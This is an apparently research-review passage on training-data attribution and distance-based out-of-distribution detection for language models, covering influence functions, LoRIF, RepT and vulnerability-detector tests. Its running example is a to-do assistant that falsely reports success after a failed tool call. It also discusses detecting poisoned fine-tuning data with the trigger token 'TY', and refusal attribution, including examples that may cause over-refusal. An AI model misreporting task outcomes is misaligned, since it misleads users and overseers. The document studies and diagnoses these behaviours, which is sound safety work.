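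A close overall match between evaluation and deployment data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. In the password game, they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, and the original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

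## Tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. An input's distance from the training data can show whether similar examples exist, but not whether they influenced the output.

If the to-do assistant reports success after a failed tool call, attribution might trace the false report to hundreds of training conversations in which the calls succeeded, from which the assistant learned to end every request by saying it was done.

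### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For 10,000 examples, this takes 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from the model that already exists. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out the calculation for fine-tuning data, which has three steps:

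1. Upweight one example. Training minimises the average loss $L$ over $N$ examples. Give example $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} L(z_j, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i, \theta)\right].$$

2. Follow the change in the parameters. At a minimum, the gradient of the bracketed expression is zero. The extra weight disturbs this balance, and the parameters move until the gradient is zero again. For a small $\epsilon$, they move at the rate

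$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.

3. Follow the change in the output. Let $f$ be any smooth measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_i$ on $f$ is

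$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta).$$

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would raise $f$. Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so the predicted effect of removal is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)/N$.

As a toy example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and four training examples, each with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, where $a$ is 0 for three examples and 4 for the last. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, and $H$ is 1. The last example has gradient $1 - 4 = -3$, so its influence on $\theta$ is 3, and the formula predicts that removing it will lower $\theta$ by 3/4, to 0.25. Retraining gives 0. The estimate is off because removing a quarter of the data is not a small change. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be off by only 0.1%.

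The choice of $f$ affects which examples rank highest. *Concept Influence* (2026), as cited by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, found that measuring influence on the ordinary loss tends to pick out examples related to generic concepts in the query, and that directly targeting the trait of interest is better at recovering the relevant examples. For the to-do assistant, a developer could define $f$ as the log-probability of "added to your list" minus that of "I couldn't add it". This leaves out the influence of examples that affect only tone or grammar.

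### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would take about 256 exabytes of memory to store, even without inverting the matrix.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks to convergence and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual corrections make the matrix invertible, but the result then differs somewhat from the effect of leaving an example out.

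Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, describe a common substitute for the Hessian,

$$H \approx G^\top G + \lambda I,$$

where each row of $G$ is the gradient of one training example and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This resembles the regularised covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance, with gradients in place of representations. Directions in which many training gradients are large count for less.

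Gradients have billions of entries, so most methods project them onto far fewer random directions and treat each layer separately. But for one layer of GPT-2 small, keeping even a sixteenth of the dimensions requires a projection matrix of more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF compresses both the matrix and the stored gradients by keeping only their strongest patterns. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, this cut storage by a factor of 20 compared with LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on, and slightly reduced quality.

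A more accurate approximation, EK-FAC, builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices but recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. On GPT-2 small, it took 20 hours to score 487 test passages, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF's most accurate setting.

### Similar representations and similar gradients

A method that needs far less compute ranks training examples by how similar their representations are to the query's, much as nearest-neighbour distance does. Gradient similarity instead compares how training on each of two examples would change the model's parameters.

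The difference is easy to see in the output layer. Let $h$ be the representation, $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token, and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output weights is $(p - y)h^\top$, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is

$$(h_1 \cdot h_2)\,\big((p_1 - y_1)\cdot(p_2 - y_2)\big).$$

The left-hand factor is representation similarity, and the right-hand factor compares the model's errors. Suppose two conversations contain the same failed tool call, with representation (1, 0), and the model gives the replies "saved" and "failed" a probability of 0.5 each. The first conversation continues with "saved" and the second with "failed". The representation similarity is 1, but the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the gradient product is −0.5. Training on either conversation makes the other's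 reply less likely. A coverage score computed from the prompts alone would count both conversations as equal support.

Li, Le and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity on OLMo-3-7B. A language model graded the top training example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The tail-patch score measures how much the probability of the model's response rises after one extra training step on the top eight examples.

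| Method | Relevance of top example | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

Representation similarity found more relevant-looking examples than LoGRA did, but training on them had much less effect. The tail-patch score, which measures this effect, may favour gradient methods because it applies the same gradients that they compare. A test on GPT-2 small avoids this problem. Researchers retrained the model on 100 random halves of its data and used the attribution scores to predict each retrained model's loss on test passages. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.01 for representation similarity. The representations came only from the last token at the last layer, and another choice might have done better.

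In a case study, the researchers looked for training examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries but that representation similarity did not retrieve. One was a request for a discriminatory monologue, presented as neutral documentation of a fictional future. In the training response, the assistant considers the safety problem, then writes the monologue anyway. This example influenced queries that looked nothing like it, including writing about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and analysing a legal negligence case. The researchers suggest the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

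They selected this example because it fitted the pattern they were looking for, and they did not report retraining without it. An example may also rank first for many unrelated queries just because its gradient resembles many others. But if their interpretation is right, training data can shape behaviour in situations that would count as uncovered under a distance score. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect, in which training on advice chats improved Claude's behaviour as an agent.

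### Finding planted examples

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of similarity in a method called RepT. It joins the representation of the last prompt token to the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first response token. The prompt token's representation describes the situation, and the gradient describes how the response token's representation would have to change to produce the response. RepT then ranks training examples by cosine similarity between these joined vectors. It doesn't compute gradients for the model's parameters, so it needs only 14 kilobytes per example for a 7-billion-parameter model.

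RepT was tested on three models fine-tuned on 4,750 harmless examples and 250 harmful ones, by tracing the models' harmful outputs back to that data. On average, 97–99% of the 250 training examples RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 24–29% for LESS, the best of six rival methods, and 5% for random choice.

Planted data makes this test easy because the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, so they differ in topic and style. The test prompts came from the same collection as the planted examples, so a method that could only recognise the collection would get a perfect score without measuring influence. In a second test, the poisoned examples covered the same topics as the clean ones, and RepT again found nearly all the poisoned examples. But every poisoned prompt began with the trigger token "TY". The conversations that teach a to-do assistant to report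 false successes have no such marker, and each is a good example of how to handle a successful call.

Finding planted examples is also different from finding the examples that most affect a model's behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Fine-tuning a model on the mixture made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then tried several methods of choosing 6,000 examples to remove, retraining the model each time.

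| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of planted examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the planted examples than the method based on activation changes, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals misbehaved twice as often. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour could therefore rank attribution methods in the wrong order by comparing their precision on planted data.

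### Attribution through sparse features

An influence score says how much an example matters but not which part of the model's behaviour it changes. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, address this with SAE features. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request:

1. They chose 75 SAE features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts.
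2. They fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of a reply starting with "I can't" from those features. Its weights serve as a simplified description, or surrogate, of the model's refusal policy.
3. For each of 200 training pairs, they took a single training step and measured how the features and the refusal probabilities changed on a separate set of prompts.
4. From these changes, they calculated how the pair shifts each of the surrogate's weights.

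Half of the pairs were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests with helpful answers. Some pairs taught something other than what their author intended. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but also affected features for religious groups and copyright. A refusal of a crude sexual question had its strongest effect on a feature for ordinary information requests, which could make the model refuse harmless questions.

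These explanations are no more reliable than the surrogate, which predicted refusals 1.6 to 13.9 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common outcome, depending on the prompts. The advantage was smallest (69.6% against 68.0%) on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts that Habibi and colleagues then used to test whether the method could improve a dataset.

In that test, fine-tuning on all 200 pairs gave 79.5% accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Using an automatic rule to remove badly targeted pairs gave 80.0%. Removing pairs after people reviewed them with the help of the attributions gave 84.0%. That gain of 4.5 points over using all the pairs amounts to nine of the 200 test prompts, and it comes from a single training run. There was no comparison with removing the same number of pairs at random. The original model scored 85.0% before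 this fine-tuning, but it refused only 74% of harmful requests, compared with 96% for the model trained on the reviewed data.

### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Removing examples and retraining is the strongest test of attribution, but it takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to only four test samples. Li, Le and colleagues needed 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, because they repeated every removal with 50 random seeds to average out noise. The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects was 0.40, so the scores are informative about single removals but leave much of the ordering unexplained.

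Larger removals also changed perplexity in the predicted direction. Removing the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 training passages raised the model's perplexity on the test passage by 0.87, averaged over ten passages, while removing the 128 lowest-ranked lowered it by 0.07.

The results are much worse for general habits of chat models. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest, then retrained. Most removals reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings or concerns were valid, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say so less often. The exception was refusal, which did fall when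 the top-ranked examples were removed.

They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings the persona out. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same habits. If they are right, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible for the habits, so attribution cannot find one. They approximated the original fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights on 1% of the data, so the full process might give different results.

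Luo and colleagues tested whether four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. Removing the most influential 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, or doubling its weight, did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses in the influential examples worked much better than rewriting those in random ones. They found a similar pattern with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table gives this model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and training on the unmodified data gave 0.841. The influential examples are those predicted to support refusal most.

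| Change to the training data | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the influential examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, although attribution predicted it would lower it more. Rewriting the influential examples to comply lowered the score far more than rewriting random ones. So attribution did find examples that could strongly affect refusal, even though it did not predict the effect of deleting them. This may be because many other examples also teach refusal, so deleting a few has little effect, while rewriting a few to teach the opposite introduces something new.

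Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without every sentence that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences were probably responsible for those correct answers. They then checked how many of the ten training examples ranked highest by each attribution method came from the removed sentences. For the best method, the figure was up to 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35%.

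The other retrieved sentences were often indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples under one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A developer who reads the top-ranked examples can therefore expect to find useful leads, but not all the data responsible.

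### Whether low attribution means missing support

If no training example has much influence on an answer, the training data may not support that answer, but low influence scores can also have several other causes.

An influence score can be low because the training data strongly supports the answer. Suppose all 1,000 examples in the one-parameter model have $a = 4$. Training sets $\theta$ to 4, where every example has a gradient of zero, so every influence is zero, although the data completely determines the answer. The effect is milder in language models. In the output-layer example, if the model gives the correct reply probability 0.5 on both the query and a matching training example, the error product is 0.5. If it has learned to give that reply probability 0.99 on both, the product is 0.0002. The inverse Hessian offsets some of this difference, but the constant $\lambda$ limits how much.

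Redundancy has a similar effect, because removing one of many near-duplicates changes little even when removing all of them would change the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy and distracting text both lower attribution performance. Standard gradient methods also average the loss over a whole document, which can hide one relevant sentence in a long conversation. In the paper, scoring tokens separately and combining the highest scores works better.

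Response length also affects gradient size. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, since a long response averages over many tokens whose gradients partly cancel out. Dividing each gradient by its norm removes the difference in size but can create new distortions. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment on facts, 22% of the top examples were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which they attribute to this normalisation. Habibi and colleagues did not normalise because doing so reversed the order they expected between refusals and helpful answers.

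Rankings discard the scale, so some example always comes first, even if nothing in the data is relevant. A language model rated 16–18% of LoRIF's top examples completely irrelevant to the query. For each of these queries, the ranking doesn't show whether LoRIF missed a relevant training example or the data contained none.

High attribution doesn't prove that the training data supports the right behaviour either. When the to-do assistant falsely reports success, that reply may be strongly attributed to the examples of successful calls that taught it. *DataDignity* (2026) makes a related point about factual answers, that a document can closely resemble the question without having supplied the crucial fact. To check support for the right behaviour, a developer has to attribute both the reply the assistant gave and the one it should have given, such as "I couldn't add that".

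### Comparing top scores with those of familiar inputs

One way to give the scores a scale is to compare them with scores for inputs that the training data is known to cover. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Before fine-tuning, set aside $n$ familiar conversations with good replies. They must stay out of training, or each would be its own most influential example.
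2. Attribute each good reply to the reference set and average its ten highest scores. Call the result $s_i$ for conversation $i$.
3. For a deployment input, write or generate the reply the assistant should give, and calculate $s$ in the same way.
4. Compare $s$ only with familiar conversations whose replies have similar length and similar probability under the model, since both affect the size of the gradient.
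5. Calculate the share of comparable conversations that score as low,

$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ now counts only the comparable conversations.

If four of 999 comparable conversations score as low as the new input, $q$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A small $q$ means that the training data gives the right reply much less support than is usual for replies of its kind, though the model may still have learned that reply in pretraining.

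Step 4 matters most for unfamiliar inputs. The correct reply to a failed call may have a low probability, which makes its gradient large and could raise its attribution scores even if no training example is relevant. If too few familiar replies have a similarly low probability to allow a comparison, the developer should treat the result as inconclusive.

The procedure also needs a test in which the right answer is known. A developer could fine-tune one copy of the assistant on data that includes failed tool calls and another on data that doesn't, then calculate $q$ for new failed calls with each copy. If the scores are useful, $q$ should be low only for the copy that never saw a failed call. The pairs of models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained would allow the same comparison for grammar and facts. Repeating the test with a second attribution method would be worthwhile, because *On Representational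 and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single approach may give an incomplete view of how data influences a model.

Computing time limits where a developer can use attribution. LoRIF's most accurate setting for OLMo-3-7B took 72 hours to process 2.2 million training examples, then about half a second per query when scoring 1,000 queries together. A Mahalanobis distance takes milliseconds to compute. It therefore makes sense to screen all traffic by distance and run attribution only on the flagged conversations, to find which training examples the assistant was extrapolating from.

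## Testing whether distance predicts errors

Screening traffic by distance is worthwhile only if the model errs more often on distant inputs. Theory guarantees this only under assumptions that a developer can't verify for a language model, so the developer has to test whether it holds on inputs where the model's errors are already known.

### What a distance can guarantee

Suppose that moving an input by one unit of distance changes the model's loss by at most $L$. If a reference example has loss $e$ and a deployment input lies at distance $r$ from it, the loss on that input is at most

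$$e + Lr.$$

If $L = 2$, $e = 0.05$ and the loss runs from 0 to 1, then the loss at $r = 0.1$ is at most 0.25. At $r = 0.5$ the limit is 1.05, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. With these values, the bound is informative only at distances below 0.475.

Nobody knows $L$ for a large language model, because it is a worst case over all pairs of inputs and testing can only give a lower limit. If two conversations lie 0.1 apart and have losses of 0 and 0.6, $L$ is at least 6, but an untested pair could require a larger value. Multiplying the most each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper limit, but if each of 36 layers could double a distance, that limit would be about 69 billion. The problem is worse when behaviour is either right or wrong, because one changed word can turn a truthful report of a failed tool call into a false one.

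The bound also requires nearby inputs to have similar right answers. If a company's refund policy has changed, a customer's question can be at distance 0 from a training example whose answer is now wrong, yet the bound on the loss is still 0.05. Feature collapse also violates this requirement, because it gives inputs with different right answers the same representation.

### Density depends on the coordinates

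Distance scores are rough measures of density, meaning how thickly the reference examples are packed around an input. A perfect estimate of density might therefore seem to give a perfect detector. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that it doesn't, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ gives each input $x$ a new coordinate $z = f(x)$, then in one dimension

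$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes each input, with density $2x$. An input at 0.9 has density 1.8 and an input at 0.1 has density 0.2, so a detector that flags low density ranks the second as more unusual. Describing the same inputs by $z = x^4$ loses no information, but it changes the density to $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$, which is about 0.6 for the first input and 50 for the second. The detector now ranks the first as more unusual.

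Le Lan and Dinh show that changing the coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data onto a standard bell curve therefore doesn't remove the ranking's dependence on coordinates.

Each layer of a language model in effect describes the input in new coordinates, which is one reason the choice of layer matters so much. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect Mahalanobis distance, since the covariance changes to match, but layers also apply nonlinear changes, which can affect it. The argument applies only partly to perplexity, because perplexity uses probabilities of discrete tokens. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that arbitrary choices about how to split text into tokens can have a similar effect.

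Their remedy is to divide the density of the reference data by the density of a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If the background in the example is uniform in $x$, the ratio is $2x$ in either set of coordinates. For two Gaussian distributions, relative Mahalanobis distance equals −2 times the logarithm of such a ratio, plus a constant. The developer still has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

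In reply, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) identifies a case in which density alone is enough. The best possible score ranks inputs by $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the density of unfamiliar inputs divided by that of familiar ones. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so ranking by low $p_{\text{in}}$ gives the same order. But inputs spread evenly in $x$ are bunched together in $z$, so whether the assumption holds can depend on the representation.

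Experiments confirm that the representation matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated density from the features of several pretrained image encoders, with ImageNet photographs as the reference set and iNaturalist photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.993 with DINOv2 and 0.414 with MAE, both of which were trained without labels. Nearest-neighbour distance gave 0.991 and 0.480 with the same two encoders, so changing the encoder affected the results far more than replacing density with distance.

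*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) avoids the dependence on coordinates by using the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. Changing coordinates adds a term to the log-density, but that term doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient stays the same.

### When a detector can learn from familiar data alone

A more general limit applies to every score that a developer fits only to reference data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as the reference set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible when the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may then overlap.

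Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all traffic is unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs all fall in one tenth of that interval, which could be any of the ten. A developer who knew which tenth could flag everything in it, catching all the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flagging 10% of the familiar ones, for a total error of 5%. A detector fitted only to familiar data can't identify that tenth. If it flags a share $f$ of the interval, it wrongly flags a share $f$ of familiar inputs and, averaged over the ten possibilities, misses a share $1 - f$ of unfamiliar ones. Its average error is $\frac{1}{2}f + \frac{1}{2}(1 - f)$, or 50%, regardless of how much reference data it has.

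Fang and colleagues find that detection can fail even without overlap. They also prove that it can succeed in more restricted cases, including when images differ clearly from the reference set in both content and style. They advise designing different algorithms for different scenarios rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give the most useful reply for distance scores in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They assume that every unfamiliar input lies farther than a known distance $\tau$ from the region of familiar inputs. A detector can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each reference example and flag everything outside the balls. Under this assumption, it never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region. This is nearest-neighbour distance with $k =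 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$.

Covering the region can take an impossible amount of data. If familiar inputs are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube ten times as wide as $\tau$, covering it takes more than $10^{21}$ balls of radius $\tau$. Real representations may be concentrated in far fewer directions, which would reduce that number. The larger problem is that a developer cannot learn $\tau$ from the reference data.

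### Unfamiliarity is a different question from error

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that even a good measure of familiar data can make a poor detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags only large values and reaches 0.921, because its centre happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar inputs.

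They found the same conflict in the features of an image classifier. As they replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the fit to familiar images got worse and detection of unfamiliar ones improved. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that suited one kind made other kinds harder to detect.

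To estimate the best result any distance could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest encoder, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest comparison was below 0.95. They call the shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

One answer is to measure distance in a representation that keeps information about the domain, as *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) recommends. The paper proves that supervised training on a single domain discards this information. But having the information is not enough. In the 19 combinations of model and data that Balachandran (2026) tested in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, classifiers trained with labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched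 them.

A developer seldom needs to know whether an input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues say that a model should often handle a mild change, such as images from another hospital, rather than flag it. The harmless Swahili conversations that set off false alarms in the experiment by Feng and colleagues are another example. A developer can therefore accept that distance is an imperfect test of where an input came from, and check whether it predicts mistakes instead.

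### Testing distance on vulnerability detectors

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tested this on models that detect security flaws in C and C++ code. The dataset has 8,065 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its patched version. The model labels each function as vulnerable or safe, and since half are vulnerable, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The study cuts long functions down to the changed lines and the code around them, which makes the task easier to run but less like scanning a whole program.

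The main classifier was a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, and it was right 61.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, managed 62.7%. The 845 test pairs fall into five groups:

| Test group | Share of test pairs | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.2% | Ordinary held-out pairs |
| Seen pattern | 18.9% | Same type of flaw and similar fix |
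| New pattern | 21.1% | Same type of flaw, but no similar fix |
| New project | 17.5% | No code from the same project |
| Later disclosure | 14.3% | Flaws disclosed in 2024, later than those in training |

The score is a nearest-neighbour distance, equal to 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a function's whitened vector and those of its $k$ closest training examples. Ievtushenko and colleagues first measured how well the score separates the last three groups from the familiar ones. Each figure below is the layer's best AUROC across the other settings, so the mean in a row can come from different settings than the group results.

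| Layer | Mean of the three groups | New pattern | New project | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| 12 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 0.729 |

The table omits layer 0, where every AUROC is exactly 0.500 because all inputs have the same representation. That representation is the vector of a marker token that starts every input, and it doesn't vary until the first layer adds context. Layer 3 has the best mean AUROC, but new patterns are easiest to distinguish at layer 10.

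A single neighbour worked best, with the mean AUROC falling from 0.739 at $k = 1$ to 0.676 at $k = 10$ and 0.598 at $k = 100$. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that code counts as familiar if it matches even one recurring pattern in the training data. Without whitening, the best result was 0.710. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.547, but they used a simplified version that ignores correlations between activations, so this is weak evidence about the full method.

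### A large drop in accuracy and a weak ranking

When the 1,690 test functions were sorted by distance and divided into ten equal bins, CodeBERT's accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest bin and 47.9% in the farthest. The share of patched functions that it wrongly classified as vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

Yet distance ranked individual errors above correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.593. The two results are compatible because the extreme bins contain few of the errors. The reported accuracies imply that the model made about 650 errors, about 88 of them in the farthest bin. Flagging that bin would catch 13.5% of the errors, compared with 10% for flagging the same number of functions at random.

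Much of the decline also happens close to the training data. Accuracy over the three nearest bins was 71.6%, so the second and third bins must average about 66%, far below the first. Ievtushenko and colleagues propose leaving the four farthest bins to human analysts and cite 71.6% as the accuracy on the retained code, but that figure omits the three middle bins. Including them gives about 67%, roughly 5 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy, with 40% of the functions sent to a person.

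Distances computed with pretrained CodeBERT predicted the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder even less well, with an AUROC of 0.556. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that distance adds information that confidence lacks, but they don't report how well confidence predicts the same errors. Average confidence can stay almost level across the bins even if Qwen is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones within each bin.

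### Checking the conclusions

Later disclosures had the highest mean distance of any test group (0.705), but the model was less accurate on new projects, which were closer (about 0.65). Its accuracy was 57.4% on later disclosures and 51.7% on new projects. In new projects the model wrongly flagged 50.7% of the patched functions, while among later disclosures its most common error was missing real flaws.

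Ievtushenko and colleagues describe high distance as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for severe degradation". Their own results by type of flaw contradict the first half of this:

| Type of flaw | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Memory buffer error | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| Use after free | 0.566 | 54.2% |
| Double free | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| Null pointer dereference | 0.659 | 60.0% |

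A "use after free" flaw occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. Accuracy was lowest for these flaws among the seven types in the study, even though their distance was only moderate and there were 1,636 training examples. Recognising one requires following a piece of memory through the program, and a short excerpt may not show enough. More examples of the same kind might not help, and a distance score would not reveal the problem.

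The paired design also shows how errors arise close to familiar code. In new projects, the model labelled both members of a pair correctly in only 18.9% of cases. Given its accuracy of 51.7%, it must have given both functions the same label in about two thirds of pairs, and so got one of them wrong. A patch may change only a few tokens, which leaves the representation nearly unchanged but reverses the correct label. $L$ then becomes very large, and the distance bound is almost uninformative.

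The labels of nearby examples help with some of these cases. Ievtushenko and colleagues compared each patched function's distance to vulnerable training examples with its distance to patched ones. The model wrongly flagged 9.4% of the patched functions in the lowest-risk tenth by this measure and 58.8% of those in the highest-risk tenth. The best version of the measure ranked false alarms with an AUROC of 0.636. An assistant's training data doesn't come with two labels like these, but a developer could check whether the nearest examples demonstrate the right reply or a plausible wrong one.

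The paper also claims that fine-tuning makes the representation worse at detecting unfamiliar code. The pretrained encoder scored 0.739 and the best fine-tuned one 0.735, a difference too small to support the claim without repeated training runs. The weaker results in late layers are not good evidence either. Each layer's figure appears to be the best across all versions of the encoder, including the pretrained one, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the decline.

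They also chose layer 3, whitening and $k = 1$ because this combination best separated the unfamiliar test groups, and they describe no separate validation data for the choice. They had at least 416 combinations to choose from (13 layers, eight values of $k$, two encoders, and vectors with or without whitening), so the score of 0.739 is probably a little too high. Layers 3 to 5 all scored between 0.734 and 0.739, which suggests that luck contributed little. The AUROC of 0.593 for errors is less subject to this bias because they didn't select the configuration by how well it ranked errors, but it comes from the same test functions.

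### Unfamiliar inputs with known answers

Errors far from the training data are easier to measure when a program can supply the right answer. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, drawn from 16 families of distributions. Their largest test set used 13 families, seven of which were absent from training.

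The network largely outperformed classical estimators, even on distributions it had not seen in training, so absence from the training data was not enough to make it fail. Gritsai and colleagues warn that performance may degrade on inputs far outside the training data, and they provide a separate check for those inputs. In a language model, too, distance may affect errors only beyond some point, which a developer can find only by measuring errors at many distances.

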